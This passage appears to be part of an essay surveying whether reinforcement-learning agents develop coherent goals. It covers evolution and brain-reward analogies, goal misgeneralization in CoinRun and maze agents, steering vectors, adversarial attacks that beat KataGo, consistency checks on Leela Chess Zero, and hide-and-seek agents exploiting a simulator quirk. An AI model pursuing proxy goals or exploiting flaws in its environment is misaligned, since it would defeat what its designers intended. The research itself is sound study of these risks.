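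Suppose the litter robot can press a button to get a token, which it exchanges for a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, it learns that a token is worth 1 and a press is worth 0.9. The designers then make tokens worthless and hand them to the robot until it learns this. A model-free robot that stores the two values separately still values a press at 0.9, so it keeps pressing. A model-based robot predicts that a press will produce a token, finds that a token is worth 0, and stops. In a neural network, the two values usually depend on shared weights, so a change in one may affect the other even without planning.

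If the robot keeps pressing, it may have a strong habit, or it may have a weak record of which button produces which token. Psychiatrists face the same ambiguity with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In an experiment that Schulz and Scheuber describe, patients responded more often than healthy people for outcomes they knew to be worthless, but they also knew less about which response earned which outcome. With an artificial agent, experimenters could test this knowledge and switch off the part of the network that links the cue to the response, if they can find it. If the agent then stops responding for worthless outcomes, a habit was causing those responses.

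A test for a coherent goal-maximizer would have to cover more than one situation. Experimenters could devalue tokens in one room and check whether the robot stops pursuing them everywhere else, however it used to get them. If the robot ignored the button but still broke open boxes of tokens next door, its values would be tied to situations, even if it planned well in each room.

### Evolution as the trainer

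The broader comparisons treat a person as the product of training, and in one of them the trainer is evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but people don't generally try to maximize their genetic fitness. They use contraception, and they love adopted children. Yudkowsky uses this example to warn that intense training on one criterion need not produce a mind that cares about that criterion.

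Turner uses much the same observation to argue that agents trained on reward need not want reward. If the analogy holds, it also counts somewhat against the consistency claim, because evolution produced creatures with many desires and no single goal.

People also disagree about what evolution implies for the growth of AI abilities. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) rejects the argument that AI training will repeat what happened with human brains, which gained abilities far faster than evolution could add them. He argues that most of what animals learn dies with them, and that human abilities took off once culture let knowledge build up. AI training, he says, already keeps what is learned in the weights. Critics replied that this misdescribes evolutionary history, and that explaining one event doesn't make evolution useless as evidence about AI in general.

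Byrnes raises a different objection in *Foom & Doom 2*. He says evolution shaped human behaviour in two steps. It produced inborn drives such as hunger, and those drives then shaped each person's desires over a lifetime. He has the impression that Yudkowsky expects two such steps for AI as well. Byrnes expects only one, from the reward function to what the agent comes to want, because developers would write the reward function themselves, which corresponds to choosing the drives directly. He thinks one step is probably better than two, but says nobody knows what reward function would stop a powerful AI from trying to kill everyone.

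Evolution is also slow to correct the organisms it produces. If someone decides not to have children, nothing adjusts their desires to raise their fitness. If an RL agent finds a similar way to satisfy its desires without earning reward, further training will usually change its behavior. The mismatch between human desires and fitness is therefore a better guide to an agent whose training has stopped, or one that can prevent further training, than to one still in training.

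### Reward in the brain as the trainer

The other comparison treats the brain's reward system as the trainer. Turner and Pope rely on it because a person's values form during a lifetime of rewards, much as an agent's do during training. People come to care about their friends and their work, and most of them don't organize their lives around stimulating their reward circuits. Many also say they would refuse to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine, which would give them a lifetime of wonderful experiences that weren't real.

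Byrnes agrees that people sometimes protect what they value from future rewards. His example in *Foom & Doom 2* is someone who avoids a drug because they don't want to become addicted. A planning agent could do the same. But Byrnes generally expects a mismatch between an agent's values and its reward to make AI more dangerous.

Many intelligent people knowingly sacrifice their own pleasure, and even their lives, for something they care about more. People who refuse the machine might still be pursuing reward, but doing it badly. The thought of abandoning their family may feel so terrible that they never properly add up the pleasure the machine would give them, and a more accurate planner would enter it. This is possible, but it is hard to test if any refusal counts as a miscalculation.

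Animals do sometimes stimulate their own reward circuits, though. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever that stimulated their brains, and some pressed it hundreds of times an hour. This is consistent with Turner's account, since the rats had tried the lever and each press strengthened pressing. Addictive behaviour in humans may not always reflect a desire for reward. Bouton notes that addictive drugs can speed up habit formation, so some of the behaviour may continue after the person has stopped valuing the drug.

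People therefore show that an intelligent creature can learn from reward without becoming a reward optimizer. It is much less clear that an artificial agent would end up with human-like values.

### What the agent would lack

A friend's smile can help form a friendship shard because people are born with social drives that make it rewarding. An artificial agent would have similar drives only if its designers supplied them. Byrnes thinks psychopaths show what happens when people lack such drives. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he says psychologists who try to teach psychopaths to care about others end up teaching them to fake empathy better. If he is right, similar learning processes can produce very different values when the inborn rewards differ. The human case can still support Turner's view that values form around whatever accompanies reward, but it gives little reason to expect an artificial agent's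 values to be kind.

People also learn a great deal from one another, including fear of things that have never hurt them. In an experiment by Olsson and Phelps, which Schulz and Scheuber describe, one group received a shock after seeing a face, another watched someone else get the shock, and a third was only told that the face predicted one. All three groups showed the same fear when they could see the face. When it appeared too briefly for them to notice, only the first two groups reacted.

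Byrnes traces people's wish to imitate others back to reward. But a child grows up among people worth imitating, while an agent trained from scratch in a simulator might meet only other agents like itself. Human and rat brains also don't start from random weights, because evolution has already given them much of their structure, so no animal is quite an example of training on reward alone.

People with many conflicting values still gather money, land and armies, which also makes the human comparison less reassuring. Genghis Khan presumably had other interests that often distracted him from conquest, but he still conquered much of Asia. Most people never attempt anything similar, but it is hard to tell how much of their restraint comes from their values, because they also face laws, limited energy, old age and rivals of roughly equal ability. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence about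 an agent that might face none of these limits.

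## What do trained agents pursue when conditions change?

Researchers can spoil a rat's food to find out whether the rat was working for it, and they can run a similar test on an agent trained from scratch. During training, they always pair the rewarded thing with something else, such as a place or a colour. Then they separate the two and see which one the agent goes for.

When conditions change, a trained agent sometimes competently pursues the wrong goal, even though its training reward was right. This is called goal misgeneralization. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that it may happen whenever the training environment fits two substantially different goals. The term implies that the agent has a goal, but the same behaviour could come from a reflex, or from several drives that different cues activate.

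### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train agents on 100,000 generated levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents mostly ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies.

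An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident. The researchers worked out how often such an agent would miss an invisible coin, and the trained agents missed the real coin less often, so they may have been weakly drawn to it. But *CoinRun* (2023) cautions that a standard agent's small advantage, 3.63 per cent in that paper's test, may only mean that the agent has learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

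The agent might have learned either to run right or to run to the wall where the coin used to be. To test which, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

PPO trains a value function alongside the policy, and the value function had learned something different. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the coin's presence made no clear difference to them. The same reward had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin in one system. This is only weak evidence against the idea that reward training gives a system a single goal, because PPO's policy doesn't use the value function to choose actions, so the two never have to agree.

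Running right could itself be a goal or a reflex. We can't tell which from the wall test, because the agent would go through the wall either way. A better test would be a level where the agent has to make a long detour left before it can go right. An agent with the goal of getting as far right as possible would take the detour if it could work out the route, while one with a simple reflex would keep pushing against the obstacle.

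### How many exceptions does it take?

Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level. The resulting agent could collect coins anywhere in the level.

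Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on mazes with a piece of cheese always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to that corner. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training made this less common, but agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why an agent may not learn to follow the cheese if it is rarely outside the corner during training. Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 1, and it lies in the corner in 999 levels out of 1,000. Ignoring discounting, an agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.999, so learning to follow the cheese would gain it only 0.001. Training that stops slightly short of the best average can therefore leave the agent going to the corner.

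They propose choosing the training levels by regret, which for a policy π in a level θ is

regret(π, θ) = best possible return in θ − return of π in θ

The agent that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 in the ordinary levels and 1 in the exceptional one. If a second program keeps picking levels with high regret, the agent will keep encountering the moved cheese until it learns to go to it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its return is within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels.

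The researchers tested the idea in three gridworlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels reliably went for the cheese only if it was away from the corner in at least about 10 per cent of levels, while every regret-based method worked at 1 per cent. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and random drawing worked when the cheese was off the dish in 1 per cent of levels. The most advanced regret-based method worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share of these unusual levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

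That method relied on an exact solver to calculate the best possible return for each level, which designers won't have for a complicated world. When the program instead used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level, it underestimated the regret in levels where the agent had never done well. In the third world, this made one of the regret-based methods do worse than choosing levels at random. The methods also can't find exceptions that never occur in training, unless the program can edit levels to create them.

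*CoinRun* describes another approach, in which an agent kept learning in the test levels without any information about reward there, and reports that the agent correctly went for the coin.

Regret-based training requires a simulator that can produce the unusual cases, and Silver's company plans to have one. It also requires the reward to be correct in those cases, which may be harder to ensure for user satisfaction than for cheese. Even when the training works, it doesn't show whether the agent plans a route to the cheese or just reacts to seeing it.

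### Keys that open nothing

The third world is a version of another experiment by Langosco and colleagues. An agent in a maze collects keys, and each key opens one chest. It is rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

In the test, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay reduced its discounted return. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode doing so instead of opening the remaining chests.

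Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Keys came up more often than rewards, so collecting them may have been easier to learn. On this reading, the agent came to value keys for their own sake rather than as a means to reward. But a reflex to approach anything that looks like a key would also explain the behaviour. Or the agent might have had the right goal but never learned to compare the number of keys with the number of chests, because it never had to in training.

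The agent gave up chests it could have opened to try to collect the displayed keys, which is hard to explain if it only wanted open chests. The reflex explains this behavior best, although an agent that valued keys could have made the same mistake if it couldn't tell the display from the maze.

### Cheese or corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a study Turner supervised, looked more closely at one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese had always been somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. The researchers ran the network in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere, choosing mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them.

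Three features of the maze helped to predict when it would do so:

- the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner
- the number of steps from the split to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese

The network was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these was larger. Together they predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would go for the cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that context affects which one it pursues.

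A coherent goal-maximizer could also choose differently in different mazes, though. Suppose an agent values the cheese at 10 and the corner at 8, its discount factor is 0.9, and the corner is 8 steps away. The corner is worth 8 × 0.9⁸, or about 3.4. Cheese that is 6 steps away is worth about 5.3, so the agent goes to the cheese. Cheese that is 12 steps away is worth about 2.8, so it goes to the corner. The agent uses the same stable ranking in both cases, and that ranking gives less value to rewards that are farther away.

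The third feature matters because such an agent's choice should depend on the number of steps to the cheese, not on the distance through the walls. Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance still predicted the choice after they controlled for the number of steps. They take this as a sign that seeing cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it, much as a nearby bag of pretzels activates a shard in Turner's example.

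The effect is small, however. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese lowers the accuracy only from 82.4 to 81.7 per cent. Mini and colleagues also checked 13 networks, each trained with a different size of cheese region. All 13 were less likely to go for the cheese when it was more steps away. A greater straight-line distance had the same effect in nine, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. This is weak evidence for a drive that depends on cues.

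### Editing the network

Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network. About halfway through its layers, it represents the maze in 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. The researchers found 11 channels whose activity followed the position of the cheese.

They then replaced the activity of these channels with their activity from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, this changed the network's most likely move at the split in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent. The channels therefore influence behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

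Changing one number in one channel, out of 32,768 in that layer, often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. The agent also sometimes ignored the edit, as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese.

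The researchers also recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference, or "cheese vector", from the network's activity while the agent was running. This made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese. They made a similar "top-right vector" by comparing two versions of a maze, one of which had a path reaching further into the corner. Adding it drew the agent towards the corner. The two changes didn't interfere with each other when combined, which suggests that partly separate mechanisms draw the agent to the cheese and the corner. But adding the cheese vector didn't strengthen the pull of the cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector didn't weaken the pull of the corner, so neither vector can simply be scaled up or down to set how strongly the agent pursues a goal.

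These edits show that the network uses an internal record of where the cheese is, but they are weaker evidence about its goals. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze, so it may have removed the network's information about the cheese without weakening any goal of reaching it. A perfect cheese-maximizer would also walk to an empty square if someone edited its perception to show cheese there.

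### Rankings of shapes and colours

An agent could have the wrong preferences and still be consistent. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested this by training 108 agents from random weights to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve agents learned to find one object, such as a red cross. The other 96 learned to find one object and then trained on a second. Every training maze in this part of the study contained a single object.

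The researchers then gave each agent mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 runs per pair. They tried to summarize each agent's choices by giving every object a score, so that

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A)))

If A's score is 1 above B's and B's is 1 above C's, the agent should choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, B over C equally often, and A over C 88 per cent of the time. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A wouldn't fit such scores. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the data. In 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

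This is some of the better evidence for consistency, because nothing in training required the agents to rank objects. But an agent that moves towards whatever looks most like a cross would also have a consistent ranking, without planning or caring about outcomes. The test also averages over many mazes, so if an agent preferred crosses when they were near and rings when they were far away, its average could still fit a single set of scores.

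The agents' preferences reflected their training history. Features of the first object often kept their value after training on the second. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent learned to value the second object's new feature less. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises that sum until the agent pursues the object well enough. In a simplified version, all features are equally easy to learn and training stops when the object's value reaches 1.

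| Training so far | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The red ring starts with a value of 0.5 because it is red, so training adds only another 0.5, split equally between red and ring. The agent ends up valuing crosses more than rings, although it trained on a ring most recently. If it had trained in the opposite order, it would value rings more.

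The researchers' full model, fitted only to agents trained on one object, also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. A version that ignored the order of training predicted them nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. Each agent had only one training run, and all used the same kind of network.

These agents usually pursued shape over colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it followed colour instead, choosing the gem 89 per cent of the time. So it would be hard to predict which feature of a rewarded object a new agent will pursue.

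### Telling a goal from a reflex

Langosco and colleagues tried to measure whether behaviour is goal-directed by comparing two explanations of a path through a gridworld. The path could come from an agent heading for some square or from a "device", a fixed rule that reacts only to the type of cell in front of it. A path to the goal's old position was about eight million times as likely under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. But the researchers had scripted these paths, and the devices were very simple. A stored list of the best move from every square would also produce paths to the old position, and it would be classified as an agent.

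In small worlds, a good set of reactions can often do nearly everything a planner can. Their mazes vary too much for an agent to memorize them all, but they have few kinds of obstacle, and reaching the goal usually ends the episode. An agent may also switch between the two during training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes a network in a simple gridworld that first moved in a fixed direction regardless of where the goal was, and later learned to move towards it.

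Examining an agent's internal workings can help show what it pursues. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees, so people can read the rules and see whether they depend on the goal's position, which is much harder with a large neural network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes of a network's activity, though its example is a language model. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that neither kind of evidence can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if that is right, different explanations predict different behaviour, and researchers can test those predictions.

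*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) proposes three signs of an internal goal in language models that could also apply here. The agent commits to the goal before it acts, keeps it active while pursuing it, and can reach it by different means. The Sokoban agent that formed routes before moving, and formed new ones when walls appeared, shows at least some of these signs. Devaluing a reward in one room, as with the litter robot's tokens, would also show whether the agent has the same goal elsewhere. For an agent that seeks cheese, the predictions would be roughly these:

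| Change after training | One ranking of outcomes | Drives tied to cues | Fixed reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese looks nearer but takes as many steps | No change | Goes for cheese more often | No change |
| The usual route closes | Takes another route | Takes another route while the cue is present | Keeps trying the usual route |
| Cheese becomes worthless in one room | Stops seeking it everywhere | May still seek it in other rooms | Keeps seeking it |

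The last test requires an agent that can learn or remember that the cheese has become worthless. The maze and CoinRun networks had no memory from one step to the next, and the researchers tested them without further training, so they would have failed this test whatever they had learned to pursue.

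## How consistent are superhuman game players?

The CoinRun and maze agents were small networks in simple worlds, and a more capable agent might behave more consistently. Programs that learned Go or chess by playing against themselves are the strongest agents yet trained without human data. They play far better than any person, so researchers can use them to test whether great skill makes an agent consistent.

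### Beating KataGo with bad Go

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play and searches ahead much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary began with random weights and used nearly the same learning method as KataGo. But it always played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. A random player never beats KataGo, so the researchers first had the adversary play versions from early in KataGo's training. Whenever it won often enough, they moved on to a stronger version or let KataGo search more deeply.

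A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points under the rules it had trained on. This worked when KataGo played with little or no search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early and trained another adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often fell sharply just one move before the capture.

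| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. At 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Running 10 million takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, so deeper search isn't a practical defence.

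The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the adversary plays badly and loses to amateurs. KataGo ranks winning above losing throughout but misjudges which positions are winning, so this cycle of results isn't the kind of circular preference that a money pump exploits.

People can use the ring attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. The attack is easy to copy because it is a general plan, not an exact sequence of moves. It also works against several other Go programs.

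KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had practised with it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. This counts against the argument that competition will remove a capable agent's exploitable weaknesses, because self-play is about as competitive as training gets, and the weakness remained until someone trained a program to look for it.

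### Three repairs

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped working, and lost all 50 games against a later version of KataGo that used only 32 simulations per move. But after more training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against that version at 4,096 simulations per move, using a slightly different ring.

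Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retested this repair after KataGo had received more than twice as much of the extra training. They also tried two other repairs. In the first, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which they trained from self-play to roughly the level of the best human players. They chose a transformer because it can relate distant points on the board directly, whereas KataGo's network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that this network learns a local rule for whether stones are safe, which fails on large groups.

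They then trained new adversaries against all three programs, starting from earlier adversaries. The table shows the results when the defending program used 65,536 simulations per move.

| Repair | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three programs lost to ring attacks. Another adversary exploited a different weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo. It induced KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board then stopped KataGo from recapturing. The adversary won 91 per cent of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move, but won less often when KataGo searched more deeply.

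Training KataGo against a particular adversary reliably taught it to beat that adversary, and new attacks became harder when KataGo searched deeply. For example, one adversary won 81 per cent of its games against the program from the nine-round experiment when the program used 512 simulations, but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096.

The rings look only slightly different to a human player, and someone who understands one can deal with the others. KataGo seems to have learned about particular rings without learning what they have in common. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same weakness never attacks the ring, so training never corrects the mistake. They haven't tested this directly. The vision transformer results make the type of network a less likely cause, but a much larger transformer might still do better.

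### Equal positions with unequal values

An adversary searches for the worst case, so we can't infer from its success how often a program contradicts itself in ordinary positions. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) measured this for Leela Chess Zero, which values positions from −1 to 1, as AlphaZero does. Nobody knows the correct value of most chess positions, but under the rules some pairs of positions must have the same value.

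If a player has only one legal move, for instance, making it can't change the expected result. Swapping the two sides' pieces and the player to move can't change it either, nor can rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns or castling. The researchers also checked whether the value stayed about the same after Leela's own recommended move. This tests the Bellman equation, since a position should be worth whatever its best move leads to. The value may legitimately shift a little as the game gets closer to its end, so this check is less strict than the others.

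The table shows how often the two values differed by more than a given amount when Leela used 400 simulations.

| Change to the position | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

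Large contradictions are rare, but some are severe. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After Black made that move, Leela put the chance at 0 per cent.

The rotated boards may look worse than the rest partly because of how the researchers tested them. They placed the pieces at random, which produced positions unlike those in normal games, and they recorded the largest difference across several rotations and reflections.

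More search made Leela more consistent. With the network alone, Leela's value changed by more than 0.25 after 11.2 per cent of recommended moves. That share fell to 0.2 per cent with 400 simulations and 0.03 per cent with 3,200. But Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm to look for positions that Leela would misjudge when they were rotated. It found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling.

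They also tested Stockfish, including a version that scores positions with a formula written by human experts. Swapping the sides changed that version's value by more than 0.05 in 16.4 per cent of positions. Stockfish uses its scale differently from Leela, so this doesn't show that it is less consistent. But Stockfish's search is explicitly designed to find the move with the highest value, so a program can be built as a maximizer and still often give inconsistent values.

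### Splitting error into bias and variance

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, has proposed a "hot mess" theory, according to which more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. To test it on AI systems, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, run a model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one. Variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. Incoherence is variance divided by error, so it is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

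Suppose two coding models each fail 30 per cent of a set of ten tests. One always fails the same three tests, and the other fails every test in 30 per cent of its attempts. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and averaging over the tests, we get:

| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same three | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails each test 30% of the time | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 70% |

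The measure separates these two patterns well, but it is a poor guide to whether an agent has a goal. KataGo lost 97 per cent of its games against the adversary at 4,096 simulations, so the measure would classify nearly all of its error as bias, even though losing wasn't KataGo's goal. And a litter robot whose only goal was to keep its battery charged might leave different litter behind every day, so its litter collection would look incoherent even though its goal stayed the same.

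Hägele and colleagues tested several language models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. This is partly because harder questions take longer. But even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent, though about as accurate.

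Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers to a question reduced the variance, but an agent acting in the real world often can't undo an action and try again.

All these language models had an imitation prior from human text. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks without one, ranging from 47,000 to 5 million parameters. These networks learned to copy an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. When the networks took 2,048 steps on their own, the larger ones finished closer to the lowest point, but variance made up a larger share of their remaining error. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they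 learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

This is weak evidence about agents trained on reward. The small networks were trained only on the optimizer's steps, so nothing corrected them when their own small mistakes added up. An RL agent learns from the results of its own actions, so training will discourage drift that lowers its reward. The original optimizer also took steps of a fixed size, so even a perfect copy would keep overshooting and end up scattered around the lowest point. The measure would count most of that scatter as variance.

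Hägele and colleagues also argue that we shouldn't expect an AI to act as an optimizer unless people put considerable effort into making it one, because optimizers are a tiny share of possible dynamical systems. This argument has the same weakness as the counting arguments about scheming, since training doesn't sample systems at random. Training on reward is already a considerable effort to produce a system that scores well.

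### Pattern-matching or maximizing?

We could describe KataGo and Leela as collections of learned patterns combined with search, or as maximizers with imperfect estimates. These descriptions are partly compatible, because the patterns supply the estimates that the search uses. They differ mainly in what they would lead us to expect from larger agents.

If the programs are best understood as maximizers with imperfect estimates, then larger networks and deeper search should reduce errors nearly everywhere, including in strange positions, and successful attacks should require more and more computation. If they are collections of learned patterns, errors should shrink in the situations that training covers and persist elsewhere, and attackers should keep finding weaknesses with a small fraction of the computation used to train the program.

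The chess results fit the maximizer description fairly well. Eight times as much search reduced contradictions by a factor of three to seven, depending on their size. The Go results fit the pattern description better. KataGo needed about 2,400 times as much search to cut the adversary's win rate from 97 to 72 per cent, and nine rounds of repair taught it about more rings but did not remove the weakness. More search helps much less if the network also misjudges most of the positions the search reaches.

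Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of more advanced AI will resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an important exception for flawed objectives. As an agent becomes more capable, its variance should fall and its behaviour should match its training objective more closely, which leaves the flaw in the objective as the main source of error. A very capable agent trained on a flawed reward, such as a misleading measure of user satisfaction, might therefore fail quite consistently.

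None of these experiments gives reason to doubt that the programs play to win. KataGo loses to the ring attack because its search doesn't find the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The experiments therefore test how consistently the programs judge positions, and tell us little about whether an agent with many tasks would rank all its outcomes on one scale.

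## Do goals emerge in open-ended worlds?

KataGo and Leela each learned a single game with a single way to win. In open-ended training, the tasks, opponents or worlds keep changing, and the agent never reaches a point where it has finished. Researchers often say that goals or strategies "emerge" in such worlds, but the word can refer to different things:

- A subgoal is a step towards a goal that the designers assigned. An agent that has to stay out of sight may learn to fetch a box to hide behind.
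- A self-set goal comes from a rule that the designers built in, such as a bonus for reaching unfamiliar places or a program that picks targets for the agent to practise on.
- A lasting aim is something the agent keeps pursuing after it stops bringing reward, finding new means if the old ones fail.

Only an aim that lasts beyond the assigned task is direct evidence that reward training gives agents goals of their own. An agent can find very clever subgoals and still have no preference about anything once the task is over.

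### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, had simulated agents play hide-and-seek among walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could carry objects or lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. At each step, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. For the first 40 per cent of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody earned anything. The only other reward signal was a penalty for straying too far outside the play area. The agents learned by playing against one another.

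| Games played (roughly) | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase, hiders run |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers climb in with ramps |
| 110 million | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

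The ride exploits a quirk of the simulator, which lets an agent push itself along while holding the box it stands on. Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. They think the game probably has no stages after the sixth, so it is only partly open-ended.

All these strategies are subgoals of hiding or seeing. The hiders build their shelters while they receive no reward, but the shelters help them earn reward later in the same game, so they need not be building for its own sake. Baker and colleagues describe the agents as changing their surroundings intentionally, but they infer this from behaviour, and a hider with a well-practised routine for dragging boxes into doorways would look much the same as one with a plan.

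The researchers also tested whether the agents' skills carried over to five new tasks. For most of these, they replaced the last layer of the network and trained it further with a new reward. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than agents trained from scratch, and better than agents pretrained to explore, on three tasks:

- locking a box and returning to the starting point
- locking several boxes in an order they had to discover
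- putting boxes on marked sites

On a fourth task, the agents had to enclose a cylinder with boxes. Although they came from a game in which hiders repeatedly built shelters, they learned this slightly more slowly than agents that started from random weights and ended up no better. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too entangled with the original game to be reused. An agent with a general aim of enclosing things should have had a head start, but the result is only weak evidence against such an aim, because the new last layer may have erased part of what the agents had learned.

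The pretrained agents' apparent interest in boxes came from how the researchers defined the exploration bonus. These agents played no game and earned the bonus for reaching states they had seldom visited. When the bonus counted only the boxes' positions on the floor, the agents moved boxes a great deal. When it also counted the boxes' rotation and speed, or when it counted everything the agents could observe, they moved boxes much less.

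### Goals as inputs in XLand

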